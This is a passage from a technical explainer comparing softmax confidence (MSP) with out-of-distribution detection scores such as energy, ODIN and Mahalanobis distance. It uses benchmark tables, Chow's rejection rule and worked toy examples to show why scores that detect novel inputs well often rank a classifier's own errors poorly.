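|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.3 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 42.1 | 77.5 | 82.3 |
| ODIN | 89.1 | 72.8 | 72.6 | 45.3 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| ReAct | 90.1 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| OpenMax | 162.6 | 64.2 | 76.8 | 59.1 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| Energy (fine-tuned) | 161.9 | 65.6 | 91.0 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6 | 71.1 | 93.6 | 34.4 | 79.2 | 83.7 |
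| Deep ensemble | 47.3 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 29.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 |

On CIFAR-40, ODIN and ReAct both ranked errors clearly worse than MSP, while their OOD results improved by less than a point. On ImageNet-200, ReAct was worse than MSP in all three columns. Its far-OOD average was lower because it fell 12 points behind MSP on pictures of food, although it beat MSP by about 2 to 3 points on objects and places.

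ODIN's error result on ImageNet-200 is close to a tie with MSP's, since both varied by almost 5 points of AURC between runs. This may be because the settings search picked a temperature of only 10 and no pixel nudge, which makes ODIN a milder change to MSP than the version with a temperature of 1,000.

The biggest gains were in far-OOD detection on CIFAR-40, where Outlier Exposure and fine-tuned energy both passed 90%, but neither improved detection of near classes. Training on unrelated images can teach a network to reject a texture or a house number without making it any better at rejecting an unfamiliar flower.

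Methods built to find errors did not make OOD detection worse in turn. One such method, CRL, trains a network to give higher confidence to images that it classified correctly more often during training. It lowered the error AURC from 75.3 to 68.5 on CIFAR-40 and from 42.1 to 36.5 on ImageNet-200, and its near-OOD and far-OOD averages also rose slightly. But in tests by Zhu and colleagues, CRL's OOD AUROC was more than a point below that of MSP on two of three CIFAR-100 networks.

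The comparison leaves out Mahalanobis distance because Kim and colleagues dropped it and never reported how well it ranks errors. In earlier work, it had an OOD AUROC of 98.2% for telling CIFAR-100 from a set of shrunken scene photographs. But careless resizing had left artefacts in those photographs, which made them easy to spot regardless of their content. When Kim and colleagues resized the scenes properly and tested them against CIFAR-40, Mahalanobis distance scored 51.76%, barely better than guessing.

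### When a method changes the classifier too

Fine-tuned energy and Outlier Exposure both changed the classifier's accuracy, which affects AURC whether or not the ranking gets worse. On CIFAR-40, accuracy was 74.4% for the normally trained network, 72.9% with Outlier Exposure and 68.9% with fine-tuned energy. The deep ensemble reached 79.5%.

We can estimate how much of each AURC comes from accuracy alone. With a perfect ranking and an overall error rate of r, the system makes no mistakes until its coverage passes 1 − r, and averaging the risk over all coverages gives

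lowest possible AURC = r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r).

Subtracting this from the measured AURC leaves the excess AURC, which is the part due to imperfect ranking. Here is the calculation for CIFAR-40, with values again multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Measured AURC | Lowest possible | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75 | 36 | 39 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94 | 41 | 53 |
| Energy (fine-tuned) | 162 | 54 | 108 |
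| Deep ensemble | 47 | 23 | 25 |

Energy's AURC is 87 points higher than MSP's. Lower accuracy raises the lowest possible AURC by only 18 points, so most of the difference comes from how energy ranks the errors. The same is true of Outlier Exposure on this dataset, though its ranking is much less damaged than energy's.

On ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.2% and ranked errors slightly better, with an excess AURC of about 19 compared with 23 for MSP. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so the gain in ranking may not be dependable. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to the choice of outliers. The ImageNet-200 network was trained with outliers from 394 other ImageNet classes at full resolution, while the CIFAR-40 network was trained with downsized images from 158 classes. Zhu and colleagues also saw accuracy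 fall with Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, from 73.30% to 71.16% for ResNet110.

The deep ensemble had the best error-detection result on both datasets, but its score is still MSP, computed from better probabilities. Kim and colleagues trained five ordinary networks, averaged their softmax probabilities and used the largest average as the confidence score. An ensemble takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and this result gives no reason to replace MSP with energy or ODIN.

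### Six kinds of medical image

CIFAR images are tiny, and a network that confuses two kinds of flower is unlikely to hurt anyone. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) reports a similar comparison on medical images, where a missed error could do harm. Its six datasets contain colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The smallest dataset has 780 images in total, while the retina dataset has 42,670 test images.

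The comparison covered nine confidence scores, including the softmax baseline. MC-dropout, Laplace and SWAG estimate how much a prediction would change if the network's weights were slightly different. DOCTOR combines all the softmax probabilities into one number. ConfidNet and TrustScore were designed to find errors. TrustScore compares the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with the distance to the nearest one of any other class. The other two scores are deep ensembles and DUQ, which measures how close an image's features are to the centre of a class.

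None of the eight alternatives consistently beat the softmax baseline across the datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that better OOD detection or calibration doesn't necessarily bring better error detection. The results support that conclusion, since DUQ and ensembles both had good reputations for OOD detection. But the study didn't include energy, ODIN or Mahalanobis distance, so it doesn't show how those three scores would rank a hospital classifier's errors.

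Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Some earlier studies had compared MC-dropout with a baseline network trained without dropout, so a difference in results could have come from the training instead of the score. Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout and, wherever they could, applied the different scores to the same trained network. They repeated most of the tests on two other network designs and again found nothing that reliably beat the baseline.

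Bernhardt and colleagues couldn't find settings that made DUQ an accurate classifier on two of the datasets. On the ultrasound scans it was right 56% of the time, against 74% for the standard network. Its results on those two datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well a distance to a class centre finds the errors of a good classifier.

Their ensembles also did less well than those of Kim and colleagues. Averaging three networks made classification more accurate on all six datasets but did not consistently improve the error AUROC. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, because Bernhardt and colleagues chose AUROC to leave accuracy out. But the excess AURC on CIFAR-40 suggests that accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference. Five networks may also give better probabilities than three.

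The medical study is a slightly less direct test of MSP on ordinary images for two reasons. Bernhardt and colleagues moved the decision threshold away from 0.5 for the X-rays and retina photographs, which have only two classes, so the baseline was the probability of the predicted class, which isn't always the larger of the two. The colon images for training and testing came from different clinical centres, so that dataset includes some covariate shift.

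### Results from 2026

These studies mostly used convolutional networks that were already a few years old. Two papers from 2026 compare MSP with OOD scores on newer networks, but neither exactly repeats the test on ordinary errors.

Li and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with OOD images and counted both the misclassified images and the OOD images as ones to reject. For DeiT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, they measured these AURCs, multiplied by 1,000.

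| Score | With near-OOD images | With far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis | 252 | 99 |
| Maximum logit | 303 | 157 |
| Energy | 356 | 214 |

MSP led these rivals even though half of the job was OOD detection. The results were different for a ResNet-18, an older type of network, trained on CIFAR-100. MSP and energy were close with near-OOD images, at 203 and 206, and energy did better with far-OOD images, at 346 against MSP's 368. Because these figures combine OOD detection with error ranking, we can't tell from them how much of either result came from ranking the errors.

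In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested error detection alone, comparing MSP with many post-hoc scores on networks trained on ImageNet. Their main results are averages over 77 covariate-shifted image sets. Most of these sets contain ordinary photographs with added noise, blur or similar damage. The others contain drawings and other renditions, or photographs that are unusually hard to classify. The table gives error AUROC in percent for a transformer (ViT-B/16) and two convolutional networks.

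| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| ReAct | 77.1 | 79.0 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |

Energy trails MSP by 8 to 16 points here, more than on the CIFAR networks. The larger gap could just as easily come from the different images as from the newer networks. Mahalanobis distance, which Kim and colleagues left out, comes within 5 or 6 points of MSP on the two convolutional networks. On the transformer, its AUROC is below 50%, so if you compare a random wrong answer with a random right one, the wrong one gets the higher confidence more than half the time.

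## Why does the best rule for one task differ from the best rule for the other?

Even a perfect OOD detector would not usually be the best detector of a classifier's errors. If we knew exactly how ID and OOD inputs were distributed, the ideal rule for finding errors would use the probability of the most likely class, while the ideal rule for OOD detection would compare how common an input is inside and outside the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues compare these rules to explain why, in their tests, OOD methods did badly at finding errors.

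### Chow's rule for errors

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and passing an input to a person costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. The posterior, P(k | x), is the true probability that input x belongs to class k. If the system answers "k", its expected cost is 1 − P(k | x), so its best answer is the class with the largest posterior. That answer costs 1 − max P(k | x) on average, and rejecting the input costs c. The system should therefore reject when

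max P(k | x) < 1 − c.

If the loss from a rejection is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should reject whenever its prediction has less than a 90% chance of being correct. Each decision affects only its own input, so applying this rule to every input also gives the lowest total loss.

The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who published it in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state it for two classes. The largest posterior is then never below 0.5, so a system whose penalty c for a rejection is more than 0.5 should always answer. They also derive a limit on how much the rule can reject. Each rejected input would be misclassified with probability at least c, so the share of rejected inputs can't exceed the original error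 rate divided by c. With c = 0.1, a classifier that is wrong on 2% of inputs will reject at most 20% of them.

Chow's rule doesn't depend on how common the input is. The classifier should label even a very strange picture of a bear, as long as it is clearly a bear. MSP is the network's estimate of the largest posterior, so it is the natural score for this rule.

### The density-ratio rule for novel inputs

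For OOD detection, let π be the share of inputs that are ID. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of ID and OOD inputs, meaning how thickly each kind is clustered around x. Among inputs like x, the ratio of ID to OOD is π × p_in(x) to (1 − π) × p_out(x). If rejecting an ID input is as bad as accepting an OOD one, the system should reject x when it is more likely to be OOD, which happens when

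p_in(x) / p_out(x) < (1 − π) / π.

If a tenth of all inputs are novel, the threshold is 1/9, so the system rejects only where the OOD density is more than nine times the ID density. Changing π or the costs moves the threshold but doesn't change how inputs are ranked. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, point out that the ratio of the two densities is the best possible score for the task. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score accepts fewer OOD inputs while accepting the same share of ID inputs.

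The classes affect this rule only through a sum, because the ID density adds up the contributions of all K classes:

p_in(x) = P(1) × p(x | 1) + … + P(K) × p(x | K).

Here P(k) is how common class k is, and p(x | k) is the density of its inputs. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is one class's share of that sum:

P(k | x) = P(k) × p(x | k) / p_in(x).

The density is the total over all classes, and Chow's rule uses only the largest class's share of that total. The size of the total doesn't determine this share, since one class can account for almost all of a very low density and two classes can contribute equally to a high one.

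### Two classes on a line

Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier receives only one measurement of each picture, x. For each animal, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −2 for apes and +2 for bears. The two animals are equally common. The best classifier predicts "ape" below 0 and "bear" above it, and it is wrong on 2.3% of ID pictures. The larger posterior is 1 / (1 + exp(−4|x|)).

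| x | Larger posterior | ID density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.200 |
| 3.5 | almost 1 | 0.065 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.0022 |

At x = 0 the classifier can only guess, but pictures there are 24 times as common as pictures at x = 5. A picture at x = 5 is very unusual, yet if it shows either animal, it is almost certainly a bear. Chow's rule therefore rejects the picture at x = 0 before the one at x = 5, while a rule based on ID density does the opposite.

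Suppose that a rejection has a loss of 0.1, that half of all inputs are novel, and that the novel inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, so their density there is 0.05. Chow's rule then rejects every input between −0.55 and 0.55, while the density-ratio rule rejects every input below −3.66 or above 3.66.

| Share rejected | Chow's rule | Density-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| ID, classified wrongly | 76% | almost 0% |
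| ID, classified correctly | 5% | 5% |
| OOD | 5% | 63% |

The two rules reject about the same share of correctly classified pictures. Chow's rule cuts the error rate among the accepted ID pictures from 2.3% to 0.6%. The density-ratio rule raises it slightly, to 2.4%, because almost every ID picture it rejects was classified correctly.

### Where the two rules agree

The rejected regions don't overlap in this example, but they would if novel inputs were more common. The ID density dips between the two classes, so a stricter threshold also rejects the middle. If 60% of inputs were novel, the density-ratio rule would reject everything between −0.52 and 0.52 as well as the two outer regions. Chow's rule rejects nearly the same middle strip. Zhu and colleagues illustrate a similar overlap with two Gaussian classes, and they see it as the reason MSP is a strong baseline for both tasks.

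The agreement can even be complete. Suppose all the novel pictures are meerkats, and x for meerkats follows a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The density ratio is then

p_in(x) / p_out(x) = (exp(2x) + exp(−2x)) / (2 × exp(2)).

This rises steadily as x moves away from 0 in either direction, and so does the larger posterior. Both therefore rank every picture in the same order, so an MSP equal to the true posterior would be the best possible OOD score. A picture at x = 5 is still rare among apes and bears, but it is about 1,500 times rarer among meerkats, so the system should accept it.

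How well MSP detects OOD inputs thus depends on where those inputs lie, as it did in the two toy datasets of Tajwar and colleagues.

### In what sense OOD scores measure density

Engineers rarely know p_out, so they cannot compute the ratio directly. If novel inputs are spread evenly, p_out is constant and the ID density alone gives the right ranking. Zhu and colleagues say that many popular OOD methods estimate a density, explicitly or implicitly.

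Mahalanobis distance estimates density fairly directly, through a Gaussian model of each class's features. Under that model, the logarithm of a class's density is a constant minus half the squared distance to the class average, so the smallest distance ranks inputs by the density of the nearest class at that point. In the two-class example, the Mahalanobis score is −4 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 5, so it ranks the picture at x = 0 as more familiar, as the true density does. With real images, though, the score can be no better than the fit of the Gaussian model, and it describes the density of the network's features, not of the images.

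Energy measures density more loosely, because ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. For example, the logits −2x for ape and 2x for bear give exactly the right posteriors, but the energy score is 0.69 at x = 0 and 10.0 at x = 5, so the rarer picture is scored as more familiar. With these logits, energy ranks pictures exactly as MSP does.

Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the ideal solution of the energy method is equivalent to the density-ratio rule. An ordinary network may not come close to that ideal, so the density argument better explains why Mahalanobis distance is weak at finding errors than why energy is. A more direct reason for energy's weakness is that it depends on the overall level of the logits.

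### What changes with a trained network

Chow's rule uses the true posterior, but a trained network provides only an estimate of it. Only the order of the scores matters, so an inaccurate estimate can still work. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) calls a score proper if an input with a lower risk of error always gets a lower uncertainty. If the softmax probabilities equal the true posteriors, 1 − MSP is proper. It is still proper if the network exaggerates every probability in the same way, for instance by giving 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 and 0.99 when it is 0.9. The order goes wrong when the network exaggerates more for some kinds of picture than for others.

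For an imperfect classifier, the relevant risk is the chance that its own answer is wrong. Franc and colleagues prove that, for any fixed classifier, the best rule rejects the inputs on which this risk is highest. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of being a bear, but the network answers "ape". That answer has at least a 90% chance of being wrong, but even a perfect estimate of the largest posterior would miss the error, because that posterior is 0.9. MSP would also miss it if the network gave "ape" a probability of 0.9.

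Correcting a network's general overconfidence does little to improve the ranking. Zhu and colleagues tested this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen to make the probabilities more accurate. Even when they chose that number using the test images, the error AUROC of six CIFAR networks rose by at most 0.24 points. When they used separate images, the AUROC fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points. MSP's remaining mistakes must therefore come mainly from something other than uniform overconfidence.

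Some errors would remain even with the true posterior. In the two-class example, its error AUROC is 96%, because a few apes have measurements typical of bears and no score based on x can separate them from bears.

Ranking the same pictures by ID density also gives an error AUROC well above chance, at 88%, because the classifier's errors cluster in the dip between the two classes. But the dip disappears if we move the centres of the bell curves to −1 and +1. The curves then merge into a single hump, and the density is highest at x = 0, where the classifier can only guess. Density now ranks pictures in exactly the opposite order to the posterior, so its error AUROC is 20%, compared with 80% for the posterior.

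A trained network is also more likely to make mistakes where data are sparse because it had few examples there from which to learn the boundary between classes. This would make density more useful for finding errors than it is in the example, where the classifier is already the best possible. The benchmark results are compatible with this but don't prove it. Every post-hoc OOD score that Zhu and colleagues tested ranked errors better than chance, but those scores all use the logits, so their success may not come from density. Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits, so it gives a cleaner comparison. In Shin and Kim's tests it found errors fairly well on two convolutional networks but did worse than chance on a transformer, so the link between distance and error seems to vary a lot between networks. Shin and Kim also used altered images, which may have made unfamiliar and misclassified images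 overlap more than they do in an ordinary test set.

### Why softmax can be confident far from all the data

The posterior of almost 1 at x = 5 isn't a flaw in the classifier, because the posterior is the probability of "bear" assuming that the picture shows either an ape or a bear. A picture of a house number shows neither, so a high probability means very little.

Many networks become almost certain far from their training data whether or not the assumption holds. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof has three steps:

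1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.
2. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. There are only finitely many regions, and the path can't return to one it has left, so it eventually enters a region and stays there.
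3. From then on, logit k equals α × s_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the largest s_k, the leading class pulls further ahead as α grows, and MSP approaches 1.

Even a small difference in slope is enough to push MSP toward 1 as α grows. Suppose two classes have slopes of 3 and 2.9 and the same constant. At α = 10 their logits differ by 1 and MSP is 0.73. At α = 100 they differ by 10 and MSP is 0.99995. If the logits are divided by a fixed temperature, as in ODIN, MSP still approaches 1, but at larger α. Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits shrink with distance from the training examples, so every class gets nearly the same probability far from the data.

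The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The scaled noise was no longer a valid image, so they brought the pixel values back into the allowed range. Each of their four normally trained networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

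Ordinary novel photographs are less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classroom scenes, so MSP separated the test images from these two sets fairly well, with OOD AUROCs of 85% and 87%. But the threshold that accepts 95% of the test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers. The problem matters much less for misclassification detection, because the test images come from the same distribution as the training data.

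### Are OOD scores even right for OOD detection?

The discussion so far treats OOD scores as imperfect versions of the density-ratio rule, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most of them are badly suited even to OOD detection. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and scores based on logits or probabilities measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

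Features can fail to distinguish OOD inputs because a classifier learns only what helps it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an OOD AUROC of only 53.7%, although the network was 95% accurate on its own three classes.

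Even when the features contain the right information, a detector may be unable to pick out the relevant ones. On four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues selected the directions in feature space that best separated ID images from a particular OOD set. Using these directions improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples of the OOD images, and directions that worked for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

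Modeling the ID density better doesn't solve the problem, because it gives no information about p_out. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis method does, then gradually replaced the Gaussians' measured shape with a sphere. At each step, the model fit the ID data worse but detected OOD inputs better.

Li and colleagues give two pieces of evidence against using label uncertainty to detect OOD images. All the logit-based scores they tested performed at about chance level in detecting pictures of striped textures, because the networks were as confident about the stripes as about ImageNet photographs. The networks were also unsure how to label the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When the researchers compared only these photographs with a set of new-class images, the OOD AUROC was only about 60%.

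A score that measures something other than whether an input is OOD can still be useful when the two are correlated. In the meerkat example, label uncertainty is the best possible OOD score. Li and colleagues' conclusion that using a classifier trained only on ID data for OOD detection is fundamentally flawed therefore seems too strong as a practical verdict. Their results do show that a score that performs well on one OOD set may fail on the next, because it works only when the novel inputs happen to fall where it can separate them from ID inputs.

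The criticism of label uncertainty doesn't apply to misclassification detection, where label uncertainty is close to what Chow's rule requires. If a photograph shows both a desk and a computer but only one counts as the right answer, the network's prediction could easily be wrong, so a low score is appropriate.

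## How can a score get better at novelty by getting worse at errors?

A benchmark for OOD detection counts misclassified ID images as ones to accept, so a score can improve its result in two ways. It can rank novel images lower, or it can rank misclassified images higher, among the correctly classified ones. The second way doesn't help separate novel images from correctly classified ones, and it makes errors harder to find. Xia and Bouganis found that much of the advantage OOD scores have over MSP comes from ranking misclassified images higher.

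### The OOD AUROC is an average of two numbers

The OOD AUROC compares a random ID image with a random OOD image. If the classifier's accuracy on ID images is a, it labelled that ID image correctly with probability a and wrongly with probability 1 − a. Taking the two cases separately gives

OOD AUROC = a × (AUROC of correct ID against OOD) + (1 − a) × (AUROC of wrong ID against OOD).

This holds exactly for any score and any test set. Neither part compares a correctly classified image with a misclassified one, so the error AUROC doesn't appear in the formula. A score can therefore improve its benchmark result by raising the second part, however much worse it gets at detecting errors.

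To see how large the effect can be, suppose a second score matches MSP on six of the eight pictures sent to the ape-and-bear classifier but raises the scores of the two misclassified pictures, from 0.70 to 0.97 and from 0.55 to 0.85.

| AUROC | MSP | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ID against OOD | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Wrong ID against OOD | 50% | 100% |
| All ID against OOD | 75% | 92% |
| Correct ID against wrong ID | 87.5% | 50% |

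The classifier is right on four of the six ID pictures, so the OOD AUROC is 2/3 × 87.5% + 1/3 × 50%, or 75%, for MSP and 2/3 × 87.5% + 1/3 × 100%, or about 92%, for the second score. The meerkat, the house number and the four correctly classified pictures have the same scores as before. The whole improvement comes from the changed scores of the two errors, which the second score no longer separates from correct answers any better than a coin toss would.

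The loss could have been smaller. Raising the errors to 0.85 and 0.82 would have produced the same OOD AUROC with an error AUROC of 75%. A score that ranked all the correct images first, then the errors, then the novel images would reach 100% on both tasks, so the two rankings don't conflict in principle. But a real score rarely has enough information to separate the errors from both the correct and the novel images. If it can't, raising the errors above the novel images also raises them above many correct ones.

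FPR95 creates the same incentive because its threshold must accept 95% of all ID images, including those the classifier mislabels. If a classifier mislabels 19% of ID images, accepting all the correctly labeled ones covers only 81%. The other 14% must come from errors, so the system has to accept at least 74% or so of its errors. MSP gives many errors a low score, so its threshold must be low enough to accept them, and it then also accepts novel images with similar scores. A score that ranks errors higher can use a stricter threshold and accept fewer novel images, even if it separates novel images from correctly labeled ones no better than MSP does.

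### Where energy's advantage comes from

Xia and Bouganis measured the parts separately. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on ImageNet-200, the 200-class set that Kim and colleagues had built, training each kind five times with different random seeds. They tested the networks on nine OOD sets, including ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, slides of bowel tissue, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

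The table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet-50, which mislabelled 19.01% of the ID test images. In the last three columns, the ID side contains only correctly classified images, so a score can't raise its AUROC there by ranking misclassified images higher.

| Score | Error AUROC | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist | Mean of nine OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41 | 85.59 | 94.23 | 91.00 |
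| Entropy | 90.07 | 85.91 | 94.90 | 91.81 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 81.96 | 94.13 | 92.06 |
| ViM | 80.62 | 78.90 | 90.13 | 92.34 |
| GradNorm | 60.17 | 62.90 | 91.00 | 85.22 |
| Feature norm | 48.06 | 52.27 | 85.65 | 78.22 |
| Residual | 47.59 | 44.30 | 40.07 | 58.45 |

On iNaturalist, energy does better than MSP in the usual OOD test. But when only correctly classified ID images count, their AUROCs are almost equal, at 94.13% for energy and 94.23% for MSP. Energy's advantage must therefore come from the misclassified images, which it scores closer to the correct ones. Because errors make up only 19% of the ID images, the identity implies that a one-point lead in OOD AUROC would require energy's AUROC for errors against iNaturalist images to be almost 6 points higher than MSP's.

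The energy formula suggests why this happens. The earlier relation between the scores, log MSP = z_max − log-sum-exp, can be rearranged as

energy score = z_max − log MSP.

Among inputs with the same largest logit, energy therefore ranks predictions in exactly the opposite order to MSP, giving the least certain one the highest score. Logits of (10, 0, 0) for ape, bear and zebra give an energy score of 10.00, while (10, 9, 0) gives 10.31, because the strong evidence for bear adds to the total. A confusing picture of a familiar animal may produce this kind of uncertainty, and so score higher than a clear picture with the same largest logit. Energy still finds errors much better than chance on real images because the largest logit also tends to be lower for errors.

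Averaged over all nine OOD sets, energy separates correct images from novel ones about 1 point better than MSP, so some of its gain is real. That gain comes from the sets that look least like ImageNet. On textures, colonoscopy frames, tissue slides and noise, energy averages 96.7% against 93.2% for MSP. On the four sets of more ordinary photographs, including iNaturalist, it averages 89.8% against 90.7%. So energy, which misses more errors than MSP, would improve novelty detection for someone who expects noise or the wrong type of image, but would do no better or slightly worse for someone who expects unfamiliar animals.

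The results for errors were similar on the other networks. On DenseNet-121, error AUROC was 90.30% for MSP, 82.12% for energy, 76.63% for ViM and 50.18% for GradNorm. Energy reached 81.87% on MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones. Entropy detected errors nearly as well as MSP on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Xia and Bouganis later developed SIRC, which combines softmax scores with feature information, to improve novelty detection without making error detection worse.

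### Why scores from before the last layer barely register errors

The feature norm and the residual have error AUROCs of about 48% on the ResNet-50, slightly worse than the 50% a random score would get. At the FPR95 threshold, the feature norm accepts 94.7% of the errors and the residual accepts 96.5%, while a random score would accept 95%.

Suppose a network has three features: the ape logit, the bear logit, and a third feature that is close to zero for every training picture. A clear picture of an ape has the features (4, 0, 0), and a picture that could show either animal has (2, 2, 0). The feature norm is 4 for both pictures, and the residual is 0 for both because the third feature is 0 in each. The MSP is 0.98 for the first picture and 0.50 for the second. The second picture is doubtful only because the total is split evenly between the two classes, and neither the feature norm nor the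 residual measures that split.

A feature score could still find errors indirectly if difficult pictures produced weaker features overall. On ResNet-50 they apparently don't, or not enough to matter. On DenseNet-121 the relationship is reversed. The feature norm has an error AUROC of 36.87%, so a wrong answer has stronger features than a right one in about 63% of comparisons.

The same feature norm can detect novelty very well. On ResNet-50, it separates correctly classified images from tissue slides with an AUROC of 97.28% and from noise with an AUROC of 97.36%. Tissue slides and noise activate the network's features weakly, whatever label it assigns. A misclassified ImageNet photograph still contains the usual fur, wheels or leaves, so it activates those features normally.

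The combined scores fall in between, depending on how much class information they keep. ViM includes the whole energy score, and its error AUROC is only about 1.4 points below energy's on ResNet-50. GradNorm barely changes when two classes are tied, and its error AUROC is much closer to the feature norm's than to MSP's.

### Can detectors tell a mistake from a novelty?

The second part of the identity, which compares misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs, was rarely reported before *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured it for 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers. They mainly studied what happens when some of the training labels are wrong. They trained three types of network on images of everyday objects and clothing, using clean labels, labels with real human mistakes and artificially corrupted labels. Between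 9% and 40% of the labels in the noisy training sets were wrong, but the test labels were always clean.

MSP's median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%. This means that a misclassified image of a shirt would get a higher MSP score than a photograph of food about half the time. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 60% or more: GRAM, ViM, Mahalanobis distance and a multi-layer version of it. The other 16 had medians of 55% or less. GRAM compares how features occur together, from the early layers to the late ones, with the patterns seen in training.

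The result also helps explain why OOD detection with MSP tends to look better on more accurate classifiers. Suppose the AUROC is 90% for correct images against OOD images and 50% for errors against OOD images. The identity then gives an OOD AUROC of 88% for a classifier that is 95% accurate and 74% for one that is 60% accurate. The score separates each group from the OOD images equally well in both cases, and only the proportion of errors differs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the AUROC for errors against OOD images was at most weakly related to accuracy, so training a better classifier mainly hides the weakness by leaving fewer errors to confuse with OOD images.

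Most of their classifiers had learned from wrong labels, which could make the confusion worse than usual. They also found poor separation with clean labels when they tested detectors on unfamiliar bird species and aircraft models. Newer results on ImageNet are less bleak. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet by different methods. The table gives AUROC in percent for three of the detectors. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to nearby training examples, regardless of their class.

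| Score | Correct ID against wrong ID | Correct ID against OOD | Wrong ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

MSP separates errors from OOD images better than chance here, at 67.70%. The OOD sets included handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, which are very unlike ImageNet, so part of the difference from the earlier study may come from easier tests.

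MSP is the best of the three at separating correct images from OOD images, yet it would come last in an ordinary OOD benchmark. At the 76.19% accuracy of the study's standard ResNet-50, the identity gives overall AUROCs of about 85.2% for MSP, 87.9% for KNN and 89.7% for GRAM. The calculation is rough because the 56 networks differ in accuracy, but the KNN figure is very close to the 87.93% that Krumpl and colleagues report. GRAM's lead over MSP is about 4.4 points, made up of a 5.2-point gain on the errors minus a 0.8-point loss on the correctly classified images.

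GRAM gives correct and wrong answers practically the same scores. Krumpl and colleagues call this robustness, because the detector works equally well however good the classifier is. This helps an engineer who wants to know whether a camera has failed, or who is collecting pictures of new classes to label, because flagging ordinary mistakes would only create false alarms. But it also makes GRAM useless for deciding whether to trust the classifier's label on a familiar image.

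Li and colleagues, who criticized the use of label uncertainty to detect novelty, take the first view, while Xia and Bouganis take the second. Researchers often distinguish between uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input and uncertainty that more training data could remove, and argue that only the second kind should signal an OOD input. Xia and Bouganis reply that a system that will reject both ambiguous and OOD inputs doesn't need to separate them. In the eight-picture example, MSP becomes the better score if the system should reject the two errors as well as the two novel pictures. Of the 16 pairs of one picture to accept and one to reject, MSP ranks 14 correctly and the second score ranks 11 correctly.

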